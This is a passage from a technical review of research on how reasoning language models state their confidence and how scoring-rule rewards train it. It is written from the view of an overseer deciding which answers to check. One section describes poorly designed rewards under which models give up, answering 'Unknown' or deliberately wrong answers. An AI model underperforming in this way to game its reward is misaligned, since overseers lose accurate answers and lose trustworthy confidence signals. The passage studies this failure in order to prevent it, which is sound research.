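Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

The two factual datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, are the most informative because reasoning barely helps a model recall facts, so accuracy stays similar. The table shows the change from the ordinary model to its reasoning counterpart for two of the pairs.

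| Dataset and model family | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, GLM-4 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| NonambigQA, Qwen2.5 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| NonambigQA, GLM-4 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |

Greater accuracy can't explain these gains. On NonambigQA, both reasoning models were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, yet their stated confidence was better calibrated and ranked answers better. Part of the difference is that the reasoning models used more of the scale. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model gave more than 80% of its answers one of the two highest confidence classes. Its reasoning counterpart spread its ratings more widely, although it rarely went below 55%.

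The count of 33 may be inaccurate because the published tables give two of the six reasoning models identical figures in every column, which looks like a copying error. Without one of those models, the count would be 27 of 30, so the overall result would still hold.

More importantly, some of the gains are worth little to an overseer. On the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, reasoning lowered the Brier score for the Qwen2.5 pair above from 0.416 to 0.305, but no reasoning model in the study beat the 0.25 that comes from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. The AUROC for the same pair rose only from 0.522 to 0.537. The stated confidences had become less extreme but still hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

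### What the trace contributes

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. Calibration improved steadily along the trace for reasoning models but showed no consistent trend for ordinary models writing out their working. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models ended up worse calibrated than before they had written anything. Forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably help, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

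The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to edit the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the reasoning model of the Qwen2.5 pair, and asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to rate its answers again. One edit removed hedging phrases. Another removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the passages that supported the final answer.

| Trace the model read | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
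|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. This is true of calibration, since removing the alternatives made the ECE about as bad as having no trace at all. It is less true of ranking, because the same edit removed about half of the trace's contribution to AUROC on TriviaQA and only a sixth on NonambigQA, so a one-sided argument still helped the model rate its answers. As expected, confidence rose after GPT-4.1 deleted the objections, but this does show that the stated confidence responds to specific doubts in the trace.

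Without hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident, but its ratings were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It gave nearly every TriviaQA answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right. This fits the evidence that counting hedging words adds little information beyond trace length.

The benefit doesn't depend on reasoning training either. When Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three example traces to imitate, all three models improved on both factual datasets. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

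### Deeper reasoning and confident errors

Mei and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion, but they didn't compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. They tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025. On the harder benchmarks, the models typically stated a confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers.

They also varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. More reasoning improved calibration on average, mainly where it also improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

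Their most troubling result concerns the questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning setting. Accuracy on this subset is zero by construction, so the ECE is just the average confidence the model stated. From the lowest setting to the highest, that average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. More reasoning raised both models' stated confidence in wrong answers, much as it raises the token probability of a wrong answer.

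This doesn't settle whether the signal got worse for choosing which answers to check. If confidence in right answers rose by more than 7 points, the ranking of answers by confidence would have improved. Either way, an overseer who checks every answer below a fixed threshold, such as 90%, would miss more of these errors after turning up the reasoning setting.

### Where the studies really disagree

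Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues found that they are overconfident. Both findings can be true, because a reasoning model can be less overconfident than an ordinary one and still state confidence that is too high. Yoon and colleagues themselves note that reasoning models seldom state low confidence.

Zeng and colleagues do present a conflict. They compared ordinary models with versions trained to imitate long reasoning traces, and with versions that then had reinforcement learning. The figures for the 32-billion-parameter models were:

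| Benchmark | Measure | Ordinary | Trained on traces | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | ECE | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| AIME | AUROC | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| GPQA Diamond | ECE | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| GPQA Diamond | AUROC | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| FreshQA | ECE | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
| FreshQA | AUROC | 0.732 | 0.769 | 0.789 |
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
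| SimpleQA | AUROC | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |

Training made stated confidence much better calibrated on mathematics and science. On the factual benchmarks FreshQA and SimpleQA, training on traces made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning only returned it to about its starting level. Yoon and colleagues, however, found a large improvement on factual questions for the same Qwen2.5 pair that appears as the first two models in the table.

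The difficulty of the questions probably explains most of the contradiction. The pair got about 72% of TriviaQA right but 5% to 7% of SimpleQA, and a model that rarely states less than 55% confidence can be well calibrated on TriviaQA but not on SimpleQA. The prompts also differed, and Zeng and colleagues left out questions that a model declined to answer. That exclusion matters because the ordinary 32B model declined 2,492 questions across the two factual benchmarks, while the version trained on traces declined 76. Still, on the questions that all three versions attempted, the version trained on traces had a higher ECE than the ordinary one (0.640 against 0.591), so the extra attempts don't fully explain its worse calibration.

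The disagreement is almost entirely about calibration. In the table, training on traces improved how well stated confidence ranked answers on FreshQA and left it unchanged on SimpleQA. On these factual questions, reasoning training doesn't hurt an overseer who uses stated confidence to choose which answers to check, but it does hurt one who reads the number as the probability that an answer is correct.

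Size or training also affects calibration. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, had a lower ECE on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, its nearest non-reasoning counterpart (0.324 against 0.515). Zeng and colleagues also found that on science questions, longer traces went with lower stated confidence and lower accuracy, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. An overseer may therefore be able to get some of the same information from the token count as from stated confidence.

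### Calibration error follows accuracy

A change in accuracy alone can change the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence. If a model states 90% confidence on every question of a very hard test such as Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE is 0.80 when it gets 10% right and 0.20 when it gets 70% right. In both cases, its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A fall in ECE between two generations of models is therefore poor evidence that the newer one is better at recognising its mistakes.

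Real models come close to this pattern. Across the five benchmarks Mei and colleagues used, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and nearly as strong for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It was weakest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.69. A well-calibrated model would have a correlation near zero, because its stated confidence would fall along with its accuracy on harder benchmarks.

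The AIME figures in the table above show the same thing. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the ordinary 32B model, which got 9.7% right, would have stated about 85% on average, and the version trained on traces, which got 65.7% right, would have stated about 90%. Calibration improved in the trace-trained version because accuracy rose while stated confidence hardly changed. The version with reinforcement learning got 51.3% right and would have stated about 70% on average, so its confidence did fall.

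AUROC avoids this problem because it ignores the scale. Kumaran measured it for two reasoning models on four benchmarks, and compared stated confidence with a calibrated token probability, which for most benchmarks came from a point at or near the end of the trace:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash, stated | Gemini 3 Flash, token probability | Qwen3 235B, stated | Qwen3 235B, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
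| SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| SuperGPQA (hard questions) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 | not available | not available |

Stated confidence was the better signal in four of the seven cases, including Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini's token probability was close to chance. But it never scored above 0.70, so an overseer relying on it would find errors somewhat faster than by checking at random but still miss many. A third reasoning model, Kimi K2, gave almost the same rating to every answer on Humanity's Last Exam, so its stated confidence provided almost no information there.

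### Where the number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B while it rated its answers to trivia questions.

The prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break, the instructions for rating, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the instructions that follow. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have formed something like confidence before it processed the instructions.

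Several experiments supported this:

- **Steering.** The researchers averaged the activations for answers rated "Almost certain" and for answers rated "No chance", and took the difference. Adding this difference at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. At the final colon, it was strongest in layers 30 to 35. There was no effect at the token right after the line break.
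- **Patching.** They scrambled the model's representation of the answer, which pushed its confidence down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none.
- **Swapping.** They replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. An activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had no such directional effect, so the line break must carry confidence and not just the content of the answer.

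They also blocked attention from the final colon to particular parts of the prompt. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but made no difference with the full ten-class prompt, probably because the information can also travel through the instructions in between. Most ratings did not change under any one of these blocks, so the line break seems to be one of several routes by which the information reaches the colon.

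The stored estimate contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was no better at finding errors than the answer's average log probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

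These experiments suppressed reasoning, so they describe a model that answers directly. Kumaran and colleagues repeated several of them on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping worked at the line break after the answer, as before. Replacing the activation there with an average had disrupted the rating in Gemma but did not in Magistral, probably because information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning trace. This information grew stronger along the trace and peaked at its last token.

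This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that stated confidence improves over the course of a trace. It also suggests that a reasoning model builds up its confidence as it reaches its conclusion, so a mistaken argument could both lead it to a wrong answer and make it more confident in that answer. The Magistral evidence is limited, though, because it covers one model, trivia questions and traces of at most 1,024 tokens, and the model rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

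### Components that inflate the number

If confidence forms inside the network, specific parts of the network might make it too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in two small ordinary models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, and measured how this changed the model's preference for high confidence scores over low ones. They focused on cases where this preference dropped sharply, meaning the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

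Tracing this difference through the network showed that the connections carrying it were mostly in the middle and later layers. Fewer than 0.6% of all connections were enough to reproduce most of the preference for high numbers, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. At least eight of the ten most important components for one factual dataset were also among the top ten for another, so the inflation seems to come from the model and not from a particular type of question.

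Interfering with the top ten components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A model that got 20% of its answers right and stated 20% confidence in every one would score about the same, so these figures don't show that Llama became better at recognising its errors. An overseer with graded answers could get much the same improvement by rescaling the stated confidence. The finding is more useful for explaining overconfidence, because it suggests that much of it is a general tendency to state high numbers, separate from any judgement of the particular answer.

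### Commitment and correctness

In a June 2026 study, Kumaran argues that a model's stated confidence contains some evidence of correctness but mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand behind its answer.

In Kumaran's experiment, a model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that a second step follows. In a separate call, it is shown its answer and decides whether to give it to a user or abstain. The standard prompt for this decision urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option. Kumaran measures how well the confidence rating predicts whether the answer was right and how well it predicts the decision. Both measures are AUROCs on the same answers, so they can be compared directly. Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as the AUROC for the decision minus the AUROC for correctness.

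For the four models without reasoning, the results on SimpleQA, converted to four-option questions, were:

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

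Stated confidence predicted correctness barely better than chance but predicted the decision well. For every model, token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. However, the token probabilities of Gemma 3 and GPT-4o also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness.

The gap was just as large in reasoning models. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B with reasoning on, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b on four benchmarks. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of the 16 cases, with a median gap of 0.16. The gap was close to zero for token probability, where it was available.

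A gap of this kind can arise even when stated confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, for example, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Kumaran addresses this by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict, as Althoubi did with hedging and length, and testing what remains. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

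This shows that stated confidence has a component that influences the decision but is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. It doesn't show that the component is a separate signal of commitment, because random error in the model's estimate would produce the same result if it affected both the stated confidence and the later decision. The test is even less informative for reasoning models, because token probability is a poor measure of the evidence for an answer once the model has reasoned.

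Evidence from the model's activations makes the commitment account more plausible. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the directions they used were almost unrelated. The decision signal also formed two clusters whose sizes matched the shares of answers the model later gave and withheld. Kumaran then took a direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probability. Shifting the activations along the remaining direction changed how often the model abstained. The model did not reason before answering in this experiment, so it remains unknown whether a long reasoning trace produces the same split.

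Under either explanation, low stated confidence and a decision to abstain are largely the same warning, so seeing both should raise an overseer's doubt little more than seeing one. Abstaining is still informative, since every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But on SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 65% of its right answers along with 85% of its wrong ones. Abstention also depends on wording. Without the cautionary sentences, GPT-4o's overall abstention rate fell from 72% to 35%.

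The consequences are worse for a system that lets the model withhold its doubtful answers and then uses stated confidence to choose which of the rest to check. The models without reasoning tended to state similarly high confidence in the answers they gave, whether those answers were right or wrong. In that case, withholding the doubtful answers has already used most of the information in stated confidence, and the overseer needs another signal to find the remaining errors.

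## Training stated confidence with scoring rules

Most of the models in the studies of stated confidence had no training in stating it well. Developers usually train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. The model samples answers to questions with known solutions, and training makes the answers that earn a higher reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence $c$, and its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

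$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

The stated confidence $c$ doesn't appear in the result, so a model that states 99% on every question gets as much reward as one that states its true chance of being right. Guessing also carries no penalty, so an answer with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model got 63% of its answers right but stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all of them. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

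### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Glenn Brier proposed the squared-error score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Later work, including Leonard Savage's in 1971 and Gneiting and Raftery's in 2007, characterised all proper rules for events with two outcomes, according to Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

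Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a model that states confidence $c$ scores $c$ when it is right and $1-c$ when it is wrong. If its chance of being right is $p$, its expected score is $pc+(1-p)(1-c)$, which increases linearly with $c$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.52 on average by stating 60% confidence and 0.60 by claiming certainty.

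Damani and colleagues instead took the correctness reward and subtracted the Brier score. A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right]-(1-p)c^2=2pc-c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The stated confidence now affects the expected reward only through $(c-p)^2$, the penalty for misreporting. The expected reward is highest at $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%, but only 0.41 by stating 99%.

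Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gains by giving its best answer. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. But the incentive is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the ordinary correctness reward but only 0.0075 to this one.

The reward is also higher when a model can tell easy questions from hard ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% earns an average reward of 0.49. If it can tell which half of the questions it has a 90% chance of getting right and which half it has a 50% chance on, and states those figures, it averages 0.53. This gain is about half of what the same model would get by moving from a constant 99% to a constant 70%, which may be one reason training tends to improve calibration more than ranking.

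### Reasoning models trained on the Brier-based reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. In two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table compares these versions with the original model and with models they trained on correctness alone. "Unfamiliar" is the average over six other datasets for HotpotQA training and five for mathematics.

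| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: Brier-based | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
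| Mathematics: Brier-based | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, the Brier-based reward reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly improved both calibration and ranking. On unfamiliar tasks, training on correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training, while the Brier-based reward roughly halved the original error, leaving an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25, which is still large.

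Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An overseer could instead train a separate model to grade the answers. Damani and colleagues tried this with a classifier of the same size, which ranked mathematics answers better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar tasks the classifier did worse than stated confidence (0.55 against 0.60). A separate classifier seems the better choice for a fixed task with plenty of graded answers, though it requires running a second large model.

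Responses in the HotpotQA experiment averaged only 249 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens. The gains on HotpotQA were smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the Brier-based reward lowered ECE from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58.

The HotpotQA model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated on one unfamiliar dataset, CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but only because it happened to answer about 90% of them correctly.

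Researchers can check whether a model's stated confidences are consistent without grading its answers. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences the model gives to its different answers across samples should add up to no more than 1. The Brier-trained model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was sometimes highly confident in contradictory answers.

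Puri and colleagues built this constraint into training. Their model lists several answers in one response, each with its own confidence, and the reward subtracts the average squared error of those confidences. When only one answer can be right, the format requires the confidences to sum to at most 1. On medical cases with several valid diagnoses, the model's sets of three answers contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three samples from a single-answer model. But its first listed answer was right less often than the single-answer model's (43% against 55%).

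### When a wrong answer pays more

Under a proper scoring rule, a model's best confidence report for a given answer is the true probability that the answer is correct. But the model also chooses the answer, and it may score higher by choosing a bad one.

Suppose a developer wants to put more weight on calibration and doubles the Brier term. A right answer now earns $1-2(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-2c^2$. The rule is still proper, so the best report is still $c=p$, but the best expected reward becomes

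$$p-2p(1-p)=2p^2-p$$

An honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever $p$, its chance of being correct, is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the model's best attempt has a 30% chance of being correct, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, so the model does better by giving the deliberately wrong answer.

The logarithmic rule, which adds $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, has the same problem. The table gives the best expected reward from an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under every reward in the table.

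| Reward | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this. They write $f(c)$ for the reward when the answer is right and $g(c)$ for the reward when it is wrong, and set three conditions:

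- $f$ never falls as confidence rises, and $g$ never rises.
- The rule is proper.
- The best expected reward, $pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$, never falls as $p$ rises.

For a smooth rule, properness means that $pf'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)=0$. These terms drop out of the derivative of the best expected reward, which leaves $f(p)-g(p)$. An attempt that is more likely to be right therefore never has a lower expected reward, as long as a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at the same confidence. Properness makes the gap between $f$ and $g$ smallest at zero confidence, so a developer only has to check it there. With the single Brier term, both rewards are 0 at zero confidence and the rule just passes. With the doubled term, a right answer gets −1 and a wrong one 0, so the rule fails. The logarithmic term also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches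 zero.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on several datasets. The table shows its accuracy on the hardest problems in two mathematics datasets and at three difficulty levels of a HotpotQA variant with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, medium | HotpotQA variant, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
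| Correctness minus Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The logarithmic rule alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy on the HotpotQA variant fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is what we would expect if the model gives up mainly on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

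The BigMath result is harder to explain, because the model kept trying on hard problems where its accuracy was well below 50%. Training may respond to whether trying increases reward on average. With the correctness reward, the model got 95% of the easy and 75% of the medium BigMath problems right, so trying usually increased its reward. On DeepMath its accuracy was between 39% and 53% at every level, so with the doubled term, trying barely increased its reward at best. The study does not establish exactly when a model will give up.

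Calibration measures can't detect this failure. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0. Developers therefore need to report accuracy alongside any measure of calibration. A bad reward doesn't always make accuracy collapse, however. In their HotpotQA experiment with the logarithmic term, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered 59.5% of questions correctly.

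### Confidence as a set of thresholds

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose a different remedy for guessing. As Tan, Lin and colleagues describe it, the test-taker is told a threshold $t$ and gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$ on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75, and the same calculation works for any threshold.

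This scheme and the Brier-based reward belong to the same family. One can read a stated confidence of $c$ as a decision to answer on every test with a threshold below $c$ and to abstain on the rest. If $w(t)$ is the weight on the test with threshold $t$, the total rewards for right and wrong answers are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt \qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Setting $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives $f(c)=1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$, the reward that Damani and colleagues used. In effect, their model is scored against a hidden threshold that is more likely to be low than high. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions has this form for some $w(t)$, plus constants for right and wrong answers, where the constant for a right answer is at least as large.

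A reward with a single abstention threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. When they later told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained with the Brier-based reward. The single-threshold reward might still be enough for an overseer who only ever needs one cut-off.

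The weights also determine which mistakes lose the most reward. Equal weight on all thresholds gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. At 99% confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer is then 3.6 instead of 0.98. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that rewards which punish overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models, which is useful when a missed error is worse than an unnecessary check. But this reward also lowered accuracy on hard DeepMath problems from 41.9% to 29.2%, even though it meets all their conditions. Training may therefore fail to find the behaviour that provably earns the most reward.

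### How the training method can undo the rule

The method used to update a model from its rewards can itself cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced one case of this to a step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, then adjusts each response's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

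Dividing by the standard deviation can make training reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the 90% prediction scores 0.25 more than the other if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't, so it scores 0.15 less on average, as it should. But with only two predictions, the division always gives the higher-scoring one +1 and the other −1. The 90% prediction scores higher 70% of the time, so it averages +0.4 and training reinforces it. Larger groups preserve some information about the size of the score differences, but the division still shrinks the rare, large penalties for overconfidence relative to the frequent, small gains.

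Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated events with known probabilities. GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, depending on whether the true probability was below or above 50%. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

| Training method | ECE, simulated | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
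|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |
| REINFORCE Leave-One-Out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed.

All these experiments used the logarithmic rule. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the bias for the Brier score too and found a similar pattern, but they did not train a model with that score. In their setting, all the predictions in a group face the same random outcome, whereas a model's sampled answers to an ordinary question may include both right and wrong ones. The two settings are most alike when all the samples agree. Both Damani and colleagues and Tan, Lin and colleagues left out the division, so their results don't show how well the Brier-based reward works with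 standard GRPO.

### Models that never try a low number

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already produces. In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to a set of mathematics problems. If a model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value is

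$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for the value, $u_i$ is the expected reward from stating it, and $J$ is the average reward. Suppose the right value is 30% and the model usually says 95%. If it says 30% in only 1% of its responses, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than if it said 30% half the time.

Training Qwen3-8B on the Brier-based reward lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model's stated confidence shifted between a few high values, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

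Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and gives each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). On a question with a 30% success rate, a right response gets a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%. Across all the responses, these targets average 30%, which matches the question's success rate. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%, CalibSFT draws equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence for every response but to imitate the reasoning only in right ones.

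This step improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. With the Brier-based reward, it lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. Accuracy rose slightly.

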